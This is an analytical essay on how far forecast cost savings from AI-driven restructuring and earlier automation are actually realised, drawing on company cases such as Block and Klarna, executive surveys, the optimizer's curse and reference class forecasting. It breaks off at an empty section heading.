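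It is hard to tell how many of BT's job cuts are due to AI. TelecomTV's *BT to cut up to 55,000 jobs in AI-enabled efficiency drive* reported that at least 10,000 of the 55,000 were linked to automation and digitisation, a category that also includes older software. ITPro's *BT to slash 55k jobs by 2030 in “brutal” cost-saving plan* reported that another 15,000 or so would end as BT finished building its fibre network. If automation accounts for exactly 10,000 of the total, anywhere from none to a third of the 30,000 cuts so far could be due to automation. BT also reported in 2025 that repairs by its network division, Openreach, had fallen by 13% in a year. New fibre lines break down less often than old copper ones, so BT needs fewer repair engineers whether or not it uses AI.

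### Block cut 40% of its staff, and its costs rose

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI tools allowed smaller teams to do more. Fortune (2026) reported that Dorsey expected most companies to make similar cuts within a year. His prediction now looks very unlikely to come true, since only 2% of respondents to McKinsey's mid-2026 survey reported that AI had cut headcount by more than 20%.

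Block met its target for job cuts. Quartr's *Block (XYZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) put the reduction at over 40% and the restructuring charges at $495 million, within the $450 million to $500 million that Block had forecast in a regulatory filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. Block also projected net savings of $800 million to $900 million a year, some of which it planned to reinvest. At the midpoint of that range, the savings would cover the charges in about seven months.

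But Block's total operating costs didn't fall. The table uses the third-quarter results in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), with the 2025 figures calculated from the reported growth rates. Adjusted operating costs are gross profit minus adjusted operating income.

| July to September | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.65bn | $3.23bn | +22% |
| Adjusted operating income | $0.48bn | $0.92bn | +92% |
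| Adjusted operating costs | $2.17bn | $2.31bn | +6% |

Analysts at the bank Mizuho had estimated that Block's job cuts alone could lower its quarterly operating expenses by around 18%, according to the news site The Block's *Block’s spending rise despite 40% workforce cut leaves analysts weighing growth prospects* (2026). That would be about $400 million a quarter. Block made the cuts as promised, but its total costs did not fall.

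Part of the explanation is that Block spent more on other things. On its August earnings call, Block (2026) said it would keep investing in sales, new products and AI infrastructure. Its losses on transactions and loans, which depend little on headcount, also rose by 66% as it lent more.

Block's forecast could still be right, because it covers savings from the restructuring, not total costs. The forecast is for savings of $800 million to $900 million a year, or about $210 million a quarter. For that to be accurate, costs would have had to rise by about 16% without the job cuts, instead of the 6% they actually rose. That is plausible at a company whose gross profit grew by 22%, but nobody outside Block can check it. The clearest saving is in product development, where spending fell by 11% from a year earlier to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). That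 drop of about $80 million is more than a third of the forecast quarterly savings.

Savings can also fall short of a forecast because of the cost of running AI, even when a company cuts every job it planned to. The human resources analyst Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026) estimated that replacing an outsourced call-centre agent who costs $35,000 a year requires an AI agent costing $15,000 to $20,000. A company that replaced 1,000 call-centre agents and forecast a saving of $35 million would save $15 million to $20 million, a realisation ratio of 0.43 to 0.57. It would also need staff to train and check the system.

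It is less clear how much of the work AI took over at Block. Estrada (2026), in *Block’s CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*, reported that Block's engineers had become 40% more productive since September 2025. At that rate, 71 engineers could do the work of 100, which would justify cutting 29% of them if the amount of work stayed the same. But Block cut more than 40% of its whole workforce and planned to grow faster. Even if the productivity figure is accurate and applies to every department, something else must explain the rest of the cut, such as dropping some work, removing managers or having the remaining staff work harder. Amrita Ahuja, the company's chief financial and operating officer, acknowledged that the remaining staff would take on more work in the near term.

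Dorsey had justified a single large cut by saying that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. But on 4 November, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relayed a Business Insider report. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and other teams. Block did not disclose how many people would leave. The internal message mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but not AI specifically.

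### Customer service at Klarna, Salesforce and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to its 2024 profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had lowered quality, and that it was recruiting people for customer service again.

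Many reports treated this as a failure of the assistant, but Klarna kept using it. In November 2025 the company said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and estimated that it had saved $60 million. If that was the total since the launch about 20 months earlier, it was about 90% of what Klarna would have saved at a steady $40 million a year. If it was an annual figure, Klarna had beaten its forecast by 50%.

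Klarna's headcount is a poor check on that estimate because most of its customer service agents worked for outside suppliers, so the assistant's savings should appear mainly as smaller supplier bills. Headcount fell from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,000 in 2025, mostly because the company stopped replacing people who left. Company-wide profits don't isolate the assistant's effect either. Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reported that Klarna's revenue rose 12% in the third quarter of 2026 and its net loss shrank. It credited higher payment volumes and slower growth in transaction costs.

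Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed the software company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, because "I need less heads". Salesforce also said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other departments, so it was still paying them. *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (IBTimes UK, August 2026) reported another round of cuts, due to take effect in October, but this round is too small to reveal much about the earlier reduction of about 4,000. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so Benioff had a commercial reason to say that they had replaced people.

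Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts within about a month. In July 2025 it announced 45 call-centre job cuts after introducing an AI voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The bank's union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing and team leaders were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 employees that they could stay. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided that their jobs were unnecessary.

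Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week did not justify cutting 45 jobs, since it works out to about nine calls per person per working day. If an agent normally answers 40 calls a day, the assistant did the work of about 10 people. Even if the assistant worked as intended, the bank would have had far too few staff.

### IBM's back office

In 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, expected the company to lose back-office roles over five years, mainly by not replacing people who left. In May 2025, he said AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources employees. IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople.

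If those were the only roles replaced, IBM had replaced about 3% of the 7,800. The true figure is probably higher, because the forecast also covered other back-office departments. We can't judge the forecast by IBM's total headcount, because AI could take over all 7,800 roles while IBM hired 10,000 people for other work. The savings would then pay for new staff instead of lowering IBM's total costs.

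### Job cuts and returns in Gartner's survey

Gartner (2026) surveyed a much larger group, 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, in the third quarter of 2025. The companies cut jobs at nearly the same rate whatever their returns from autonomous technology.

So job cuts at one of these companies would give an investor almost no indication of whether its technology was producing a return. Helen Poitevin, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, said that job cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return". The companies with the best returns had invested more in the skills and roles that people need to direct the technology. Poitevin's explanation is plausible, but companies whose technology was already working would also have had more reason to make those investments.

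The survey doesn't show that job cuts fail to save money. Any layoff lowers the wage bill once the company has paid the severance, regardless of how the software performs. Gartner's summary also doesn't include the size of the cuts. In *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026), Poitevin described them as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

The survey also had no control group, because every company in it was already using or testing the technology. Large companies often cut some jobs in any given year. The answers predate the more capable agents of 2026. Gartner, which sells advice on technology and staffing, predicts that autonomous technology will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029, but the survey provides little evidence for this.

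### The charge that AI is a pretext

If job cuts are no more common where the technology works, some companies may be crediting AI with cuts they would have made anyway. Critics call this "AI washing". In February 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that some companies were doing this, but that AI was also displacing some jobs. His claim about AI washing is more credible because he has an interest in companies believing that AI can do their work, though OpenAI also benefits if the public worries less about AI taking jobs.

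Companies have an obvious motive to attribute job cuts to AI, because doing so suggests higher profits to come and avoids admitting that they hired too many people. Block's shares rose by almost 20% after it announced job cuts, though it published strong results at the same time.

Counts of job cuts attributed to AI can't settle the matter, because they rely on what employers say. Angelo reported that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, had counted 49,135 such cuts in the US in 2026 by early May, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Some of those cuts were made to help pay for AI, whether or not it could do the work. Microsoft and Meta, for example, have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash as they spend heavily on AI infrastructure.

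The charge against Block has some support. The company grew from a few thousand employees in 2019 to around 13,000, and Dorsey has admitted to overhiring during the pandemic. Block was also already shrinking before he credited AI with its largest cut. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to The Block's *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026). Less than three weeks before the AI announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the remaining staff could lose their jobs in a broader overhaul that had begun in 2024.

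Dorsey replied that blaming over-hiring alone "misses all the complexity", because Block had also expanded into lending and banking. He said the company had fixed its duplicated management structure in 2024. Ahuja pointed to gross profit per employee, which was about $500,000 in 2019, $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025. It would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets.

The last of those increases is weak evidence that AI did the work. Cutting 40% of the staff raises gross profit per employee by 67% even if nobody becomes more productive. With the 18% growth in gross profit that Block forecast in February, the increase is 97%, nearly the doubling that Ahuja described. The earlier rise is better evidence against over-hiring, because by 2025 each employee already generated twice as much gross profit as in 2019. However, growth in lending could have produced much of that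 rise without AI, because a company can lend far more money without hiring many more people.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Block had more people than it needed, and its AI tools probably made it easier to manage without them. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that Dorsey had since given another reason for the 4,000 cuts. He said that the chain of command slowed the flow of information and that Block wanted fewer managers. AI may help a company run with fewer managers, but companies were removing layers of management long before they had AI.

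## What the cases share, where they differ, and why savings fall short

The table brings together the best estimate for each technology. A ratio is a realisation ratio unless the second column describes something else.

| Technology | Measure of accuracy | Best estimate | Sample | Quality of evidence | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large IT projects, including ERP | Benefits achieved divided by forecast | 0.61 | Unknown part of McKinsey's 6,000 projects | Fair | Too high |
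| ERP alone | Share of buyers that got half or less of the expected benefits | About 50% | Panorama's surveys, 2010–14 | Weak | Too pessimistic |
| British shared services | Ratio | 0.27 at most (Research Councils); 0.28 to 0.54 (2012 programme) | Two audited programmes | Strong for these two | Too low for companies |
| Canadian payroll | Ratio | Below zero | One audited programme | Strong for this one | Far too low for other programmes |
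| Offshoring | Shortfall in percentage points | 6.7 points, or a ratio of roughly 0.8 | 531 projects | Fair for the shortfall, weak for the ratio | Unclear |
| RPA | Reported saving divided by a mixed group's forecast | 0.6 to 1.2 | Deloitte's 2019 survey | Weak | Too high |
| Early machine learning and optimisation | Saving divided by a late forecast | 1.07 | UPS's route software | Good on savings, poor on the forecast | Too high |
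| Generative AI, savings | Average saving divided by average target | About 0.7 (0.5 to 0.9) | Those of Bain & Company's 951 companies that measured savings | Weak | Too high |
| Generative AI, jobs | Share reporting job cuts divided by share expecting them | 0.44 | McKinsey's surveys of 2025 and 2026 | Fair | Too low if cuts are merely late |

Averaging these rows would be meaningless because the last row counts companies that cut jobs, not money saved, and UPS made its forecast late in its roll-out.

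Offshoring and generative AI savings are the easiest to compare, because both surveys expressed savings as a percentage of costs. Under the assumptions that give Bain's companies a ratio of 0.5 to 0.9, their savings fell short by about 2 to 10 percentage points, a range that includes the 6.7-point shortfall for offshoring.

The ratio for large IT projects is only loosely comparable with Bain's, because McKinsey appears to have averaged the shortfalls of individual projects, while the Bain estimate is an average saving divided by an average target. Suppose one company promises to save 2% and saves nothing, while another promises 18% and saves 18%. The average of their ratios of actual to promised savings is 0.5, but dividing the average saving by the average target gives 0.9.

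### Do most projects miss by only a little?

One reading of the table is that the typical shortfall is moderate, many projects meet their targets, and a minority fail badly. Offshoring fits this best, since 52% of projects had no shortfall and 21% missed by more than 10 percentage points. In the McKinsey and Oxford database, 44% of IT projects delivered the intended benefits. Very large cost overruns were uncommon in companies. McKinsey found that 7% of private-sector projects cost at least twice their budget, compared with 14% in the public sector.

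The worst failures can ruin a company. McKinsey describes a retailer that abandoned a $1.4 billion IT modernisation, then spent $600 million on a supply-chain system. When that failed too, the retailer had to file for bankruptcy.

However, the 52% for offshoring is suspiciously high. Larsen and colleagues recorded savings as percentages, and 278 of the 531 projects had a shortfall of exactly zero. A project forecast to save 30% might easily save 28% or 33%, so it is unlikely that more than half of the projects matched their forecasts exactly. Some respondents probably gave the same round figure for forecast and actual savings, or repeated the forecast because the project was only a few months old. The researchers also dropped projects that beat their forecasts, which raised the percentage slightly.

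Other evidence contradicts the pattern more directly. In Ventoro's offshoring survey, a majority of projects (53%) either raised costs or saved nothing significant. Among the first British shared service centres, only one of the three with usable results did about as well as planned. In 2024 BCG surveyed more than 1,000 companies and found that over two-thirds of large technology programmes were not on course to meet their schedule, budget or planned scope, and that this had not improved since 2015. But a programme that finishes late could still save as much as forecast.

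The older McKinsey figures also differ widely by type of project. Among projects budgeted above $15 million, software projects delivered 17% less benefit than forecast. Non-software projects fell short by 133%, which means their average benefit was negative. The commonly quoted 56% shortfall combines the two groups.

These averages are hard to reconcile. Benefits fell short by 17% on software projects and 133% on the others, so an overall shortfall of 56% would require about two-thirds of the projects to be software. But software projects went 66% over budget and the others 43%, so the overall overrun of 45% implies that only about 9% were software. The benefit figures probably come from a different and smaller set of projects, so the 0.83 is no more certain than the 0.44.

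The pattern of moderate shortfalls probably holds for established companies that automate or move routine work, but it doesn't hold for the government programmes. Nobody outside Bain can test whether it holds for generative AI, because Bain's bands don't show how far individual companies missed their targets.

### Where the savings go missing

Many business cases leave out costs, especially the time of the company's own staff. The German financial company, for example, didn't record the hours its employees spent supporting its Indian supplier. A forecast based only on wages also ignores any cost of running the software. Bersin estimates that an AI agent costs about half as much as the call-centre worker it replaces.

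Automation also tends to leave people with the hardest cases. A robot that processes 80% of invoices may save only half of the clerks' time. Generative AI can handle more varied work, but at most of Bain's companies people still approve an agent's decisions or handle the exceptions.

Even when software frees time, spending may not fall. Deloitte reported no cash saving from the hours that Telkomsel's robots freed. BCG says turning productivity into savings "requires deliberate, structural action", which in practice means cutting jobs, leaving vacancies unfilled or renegotiating contracts.

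A partial roll-out can reduce the net saving by much more than the share of departments that stay out. Suppose a shared service centre costs £10 million a year to run and saves £2 million a year for each department that joins. The net saving is £10 million if all ten departments join, but only £2 million, or 20% of the forecast, if six do. Britain's Department for Transport had this problem when only four of its agencies joined its centre.

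Delay removes savings from the early years and can add costs, because the company has to run the old system for longer. The Research Councils' centre became fully operational 15 months late. McKinsey's 2012 study found that each additional year spent on an IT project increased the cost overrun by 15%. Its later analysis found a similar pattern only in the public sector. Longer private-sector projects may have had smaller overruns, though there were few of them and the result was not statistically significant.

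The baseline, meaning what the company would have spent without the programme, can also change. Suppose a department costs $50 million a year and its managers forecast a 20% saving, or $10 million. The amount of work then grows by 15%, so the department would have cost $57.5 million without the programme. If the programme cuts that by 20%, the department costs $46 million. Compared with the old budget, the saving is $4 million, and the ratio of actual to forecast savings is 0.4. Compared with what the department would have spent, the saving is $11.5 million and the ratio is 1.15.

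This is one reason Block could cut jobs and still report higher costs. A changed baseline can also make a programme look more effective than it was. If the amount of work falls in a recession, the department's costs may drop by $10 million even if the software has no effect.

Several small losses can produce a large one because they multiply. Suppose 90% of departments adopt a system, it handles 90% of the work it was meant to, and managers turn 80% of the freed time into lower spending. The ratio of actual to forecast savings is then 0.65. If running costs omitted from the business case take another 10% of the forecast saving, the ratio falls to 0.55.

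### Optimism and deliberate overstatement

Most of these costs are well known, so planners could allow for them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) offers a psychological explanation for why they often don't. It describes an "inside view", in which people tend to treat a decision as unique, ignore the results of similar past decisions, and base the forecast on their own plan for the project.

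A detailed plan can make a forecast feel safer than it is, because a planner who examines each step separately can reasonably expect it to succeed even when the whole plan probably won't. If a project has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of going as planned, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman described how a colleague, Seymour, compared their team with others that had done similar work. The comparison suggested a much worse outcome than the team had imagined, and that forecast proved extremely accurate. Kahneman called this a fluke and argued only that such comparisons usually give a roughly correct figure if the past cases are well chosen.

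Some planners overstate savings out of honest optimism, but others do it on purpose. Flyvbjerg (2022), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, calls the deliberate kind strategic misrepresentation and says it is lying. He proposes that bias comes mostly from optimism in small projects and mostly from politics in big projects that top managers care about, because more money and more careers depend on their approval.

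These are propositions, and much of the research behind them concerns infrastructure such as railways. But the survey by Ward and colleagues is direct evidence from IT, with 38% of respondents reporting frequent overstatement. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2013), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, argue that the two explanations are complementary. A manager can be too optimistic about a system and then exaggerate its benefits further to get it approved. Managers have an incentive to exaggerate because they get the budget, while the company bears the loss if the system doesn't produce the savings.

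A finance director could partly distinguish deliberate exaggeration from sincere optimism by taking the forecast savings out of the manager's budget for the following year. A manager who had exaggerated on purpose would then have a strong reason to lower the forecast, while one who believed it would not.

Boards presumably know that some forecasts are inflated, and may discount them all. If a board routinely cuts forecasts by 30%, a manager who expects to save $10 million must promise about $14.3 million to get full credit. The ratio of actual to forecast savings would then be 0.7 even if the project saved the $10 million that both the manager and the board expected. A low ratio therefore doesn't prove that a forecast misled anyone. Discounting every forecast also penalises honest managers, which encourages them to exaggerate too.

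An inflated forecast can cause further shortfalls when a company plans to spend the savings. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the 44% of Bain's companies counting on earlier automation to pay for AI were citing *targeted* savings, while others were using savings they had already made. If the earlier programme and the AI programme it funds both deliver 70% of their forecasts, and AI savings are proportional to spending, the company gets 49% of the AI savings it planned.

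### Picking the highest forecast

Savings would often fall short even if every planner were honest and unbiased, because companies choose the proposals that look best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains this effect.

Suppose a company receives ten proposals, each of which would save $10 million. The planners don't know this, so they estimate the savings. Their estimates are right on average, but the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $5 million, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between $5 million and $15 million. The company picks the proposal with the highest estimate.

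If ten projects would each save $10 million and the estimates of their savings have a standard deviation of $5 million, the highest estimate is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations too high, or $17.7 million ($10 million + 1.54 × $5 million). A company that chooses the project with that estimate then saves $10 million, about 56% of the forecast.

The problem gets worse as the company considers more proposals.

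| Number of proposals | Average of the highest estimate | True saving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | $10m | 1.00 |
| 2 | $12.8m | $10m | 0.78 |
| 3 | $14.3m | $10m | 0.70 |
| 5 | $15.8m | $10m | 0.63 |
| 10 | $17.7m | $10m | 0.56 |

The company hasn't made a bad choice, since all ten projects are equally good. But it will be disappointed and may wrongly blame the project's managers. The rejected proposals would on average have beaten their estimates, but the company never carries them out, so nobody will learn this.

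The result doesn't depend on the proposals being equal. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the chosen proposal with the one that is truly best. The chosen proposal has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best proposal's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen proposal's average overestimate can't be negative.

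The overestimate is smaller when proposals differ in their true savings. Suppose three proposals would truly save $5 million, $10 million and $15 million, with the same errors as before. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction implies that the highest estimate would be about $2.7 million too high on average, and that the company would pick the best proposal 73% of the time. The ratio would be about 0.83, compared with 0.70 for three equal proposals. The original paper put the overestimate at less than half that size, so differences between proposals reduce it less than Smith and Winkler first thought.

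The ratio also depends on the size of the errors and the number of proposals funded. For ten equal proposals, it would be 0.76 if the standard deviation of the errors were $2 million instead of $5 million. With the original errors, it would be 0.73 if the company funded the five highest estimates instead of only one.

Shared errors also weaken the effect. If all ten business cases use the same wrong wage forecast, they will all be too high or all too low, and choosing among them won't favor the ones whose errors make them look better. Companies often use the same assumptions across proposals, so 0.56 is probably too low for a typical set.

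Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards what the company would have expected before the analysis. If true savings vary between proposals about as much as the estimation errors do, the estimate should move halfway. A forecast of $20 million for a type of project that usually saves $10 million would then become $15 million. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities for this calculation, and a company that never checks its past projects won't have them.

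Selection is a particular problem for machine learning, where software can compare thousands of options. Analysts often fit a model to past data, use it to find the best policy, and then use the same model to estimate that policy's gains. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 papers they sampled from a leading management journal relied on this approach. They proved that it can produce estimates of large benefits that don't exist. An insurer that tested many ways of sorting claims and forecast its savings from the best result could make the same mistake.

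### Late savings and lost savings

A low ratio can mean that savings are late or that they will never arrive. Suppose two projects are each forecast to save $10 million a year. One saves nothing for two years and then the full $10 million a year, while the other saves $5 million a year from the start.

| | Two years late | Half the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Saved after four years | $20m | $20m |
| Ratio after four years | 0.5 | 0.5 |
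| Saving in the fourth year alone | $10m | $5m |
| Ratio after ten years | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An auditor who looked only at the four-year total couldn't tell the cases apart. The latest year's saving is a better guide to what will happen next.

Some delay in savings is normal because people have to learn new work. In *What's the True Hourly Cost of Offshoring?*, the Indian team took three years to reach an hourly cost comparable to the Dutch team's, and five years to nearly recover the company's extra spending. An assessment after two years would have been too harsh, but a five-year business case that promised a large saving would still have been wrong.

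The offshoring survey also suggests that some shortfalls shrink. If they shrink by about 0.4 percentage points a month, the average shortfall would disappear in roughly a year and a half. However, the survey compares different projects rather than following the same ones over time. Companies may also have closed the worst projects before the survey.

The best-known theory of why gains are delayed is the productivity J-curve. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applied it to technologies that are useful across the economy, such as electricity, computers and AI. To benefit from them, companies must also redesign work, train staff and develop new products. This is an investment, but official statistics mostly leave out what it produces.

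Measured productivity is too low at first because employees spend time on something that doesn't count as output. Later it is too high because the company benefits from training and new processes that were never counted as inputs. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J. Electricity took a generation to transform manufacturing because companies had to rethink their factory layouts.

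The error can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that counting the hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would put US productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

The theory doesn't make a failed savings forecast more accurate. It concerns how economists measure output, while a business case is supposed to include the cost of training and redesign. If the business case left out $5 million of training, the company still spent $5 million more than forecast, even if the training was worthwhile. An estimate for the whole US economy also can't show when one company's project will pay off.

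*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of US manufacturers, mainly for 2017 and 2021, so its results predate the spread of generative AI. Only about 23% of factories used any AI by 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after accounting for many other differences between factories.

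A second method, meant to isolate the effect of AI itself, gave a loss of about 44%. This estimate applies to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers don't consider it representative of companies that were already well prepared.

Unlike Brynjolfsson and colleagues in the 2018 paper, McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption rather than mismeasurement. Factories that used AI had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers in the short term. Older factories did worst, and about half of their productivity loss was linked to dropping management practices that had worked well.

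A factory can cut staff while its productivity is falling, so early job losses don't show that AI has begun to pay off.

Early adopters did grow faster later. Among younger factories, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. But this result covers only businesses that survived. The researchers also don't know exactly when each business adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't determine when the gains outweighed the losses. Their study makes a J-curve plausible for AI, but it doesn't justify assuming that a disappointing project will recover.

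### Successes that don't reach the accounts

Some programmes save more than shows up in a company's profits. If every insurer automates its claims and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers receive the saving. An insurer that cuts its cost per claim from $20 to $15 and its price by the same $5 makes no extra profit, but it has still saved the full $5. An auditor should therefore check costs before profits. McKinsey found that 37% of organisations attributed some operating profit to AI, but a larger share may have had lower costs.

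Comparisons with control firms can also miss these savings. If the control firms buy similar software or cut costs another way, the difference between the two groups shrinks even though the software is working. This may partly explain why early ERP adopters did not cut staff more than other companies did.

A company can also use the saving to improve service, for example by keeping all its staff and answering customers faster. Its realisation ratio for cash is then zero, even though customers are better off and more of them may stay.

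The gain may appear in another part of the same company. McElheran and colleagues estimated that factories that didn't use AI had 40% higher output per worker if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. That figure seems too large to take literally, but such gains could occur if one factory shares what it learns with the others. An auditor who checked only the factory with the AI would then record its early losses and miss the gains elsewhere.

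## Using the record to judge forecasts of AI-driven restructuring

A board approving an AI programme can judge its forecast by looking at how accurate similar forecasts were elsewhere. Reference class forecasting is a formal way of doing that.

### How reference class forecasting works

The method began with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that forecasters should use the results of comparable past ventures, an approach they called taking an "outside view". Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues later helped turn the idea into a procedure for public works. Flyvbjerg (2006) reported in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that the American Planning Association had endorsed the method in 2005, but that none of several hundred transport forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed used it.

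Different accounts divide it into three or five steps, but it comes down to four:

1. Choose a class of past projects similar to the new one. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* calls this a matter of "both art and science", and describes finding valid data as the hardest part.
2. Collect the results as a distribution, showing how often projects did well or badly, and not just as an average.
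3. Place the new project in that distribution. As *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out, the method assumes that a project will perform no better or worse than similar ones did.
4. Adjust for specific evidence that this project is riskier or safer than the others, a step described in the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018).

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the method usually moves the planners' best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range around it. In its example, planners estimate that a railway will cost £4 billion. They should add £1.6 billion to have an even chance of staying within budget, or £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%.

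The fourth step is the easiest to abuse because managers can always list reasons why their project is special, and the managers of the failed projects in the class could have done the same. A sensible rule is to accept only evidence that most of the earlier projects lacked, such as a measured result from a full-scale trial.

There is some evidence that reference class forecasting improves forecasts. In one experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, two groups knew the same facts about comparable cases, but the group prompted to think about them made less overconfident predictions. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) states that the method has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting. Saïd Business School quotes Kahneman calling it "the single most important piece of advice" on making forecasts more accurate. British government guidance tells planners to increase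 their cost estimates by percentages based on past overruns.

Much of this praise comes from people who developed the method or the theory behind it. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note in their critical review, *Reference class forecasting*, that questions remain about the method's validity and limits. The method has also been used mostly to forecast the cost of railways and roads, and a company's savings may be harder to predict because they depend on what managers do after the project is finished.

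Adjusting forecasts to match the average past result corrects their bias only if future projects resemble past ones, and it doesn't account for differences between projects. Suppose five projects each promised to save $10 million and actually saved $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $10 million. The promises were too high by $4 million on average. Predicting the average saving of $6 million for every project would have removed that bias, but the predictions would still have been wrong by $2.4 million on average.

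### A promise to cut $500 million by 20%

Suppose a firm with yearly costs of $500 million announces that AI will cut them by 20% in two years, starting in January 2027. It is promising to save $100 million a year by the end of 2028.

An AI-driven restructuring programme can reasonably be compared with past offshoring or large IT projects. Offshoring is the closer match if most of the saving comes from handing over routine, well-defined work, while a large IT project is closer if the saving depends on replacing core systems and changing how departments work.

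The companies in the offshoring data had probably expected to save about 40%, so the table shows a shortfall of 10 percentage points as the loss of a quarter of the promised saving.

| | Offshoring class | Large IT class |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the full $100m a year | 52% | 44% |
| If it falls short | 27% chance of $75m to $100m, 21% chance of less than $75m | 56% chance of a shortfall, with an average saving of about $30m |
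| Average saving | $83m | $61m |
| Saving the firm could be about 80% sure of | $75m | probably less than $30m |
| Timing | full saving after about 2 years on average, but over 4 years for the worst fifth | first savings after about 31 months |

The averages differ by only $22 million, but the amounts the firm could safely spend in advance differ much more. A finance director who had already committed $75 million of the savings would be fairly safe in the first class but in serious trouble in the second.

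The dates are less certain than the amounts. The offshoring dates assume that shortfalls keep shrinking at the rate the survey suggested. The 31-month figure is the average for ERP systems in the 1990s, and modern software is usually quicker to install. If that figure did apply here, the savings would begin in about July 2029, seven months after the firm had promised to finish.

If the promised saving is split equally between the two kinds, the average forecast is about $72 million a year. The forecaster should then look for specific evidence. Signed contracts at lower prices would justify a higher figure, as would a trial like the ones UPS ran before its national roll-out.

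The chance of saving the full $100 million is probably closer to one in four than to the one in two that the table suggests, because the promised savings are so large. Only 14% of the companies in Bain's survey that measured their savings had saved more than 21%, and that was probably in selected departments, not across the whole company.

### How many firms will report job cuts

The second forecast covers many firms. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations over the next year. A year earlier, 32% had expected this, and 14% later reported a reduction. If the same ratio holds, about 17% will report one in mid-2027 (39% × 14 ÷ 32).

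This is a rough guide because the reference class contains only one year. If the 14% and 32% came from random samples of everyone surveyed, sampling error alone would put the answer between about 15% and 19%, but McKinsey's samples weren't random. The ratio also compares two shares of respondents rather than tracking individual firms.

Two other simple methods give a slightly higher figure, with about 21% reporting cuts. The first assumes that the gap between expected and reported cuts stays at 18 percentage points. The second assumes that reported cuts grow in proportion to the share of large organisations scaling up AI agents, which rose from 27% to 40% between the two surveys. Around 20% is therefore a reasonable central forecast, though 30% wouldn't be astonishing if many of the expected cuts that didn't appear last year were only late.

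These cuts may still be small. Respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce headcount by an average of about 4.2% in the coming year, based on the midpoints of the survey's bands. They achieved 46% of the average cut they had expected in 2025. If they achieve the same share this time, the cut would be about 2%.

The ratio also can't be applied to a survey with different wording. Madhyamam's *99% of CEOs expect AI to cause job cuts within two years* reported that 99% of executives surveyed by the consulting firm Mercer expected at least some AI job losses in that period. McKinsey asked about cuts of at least 3% over one year, so multiplying Mercer's 99% by 14 ÷ 32 gives a figure, 43%, that means very little.

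### The case that AI breaks the pattern

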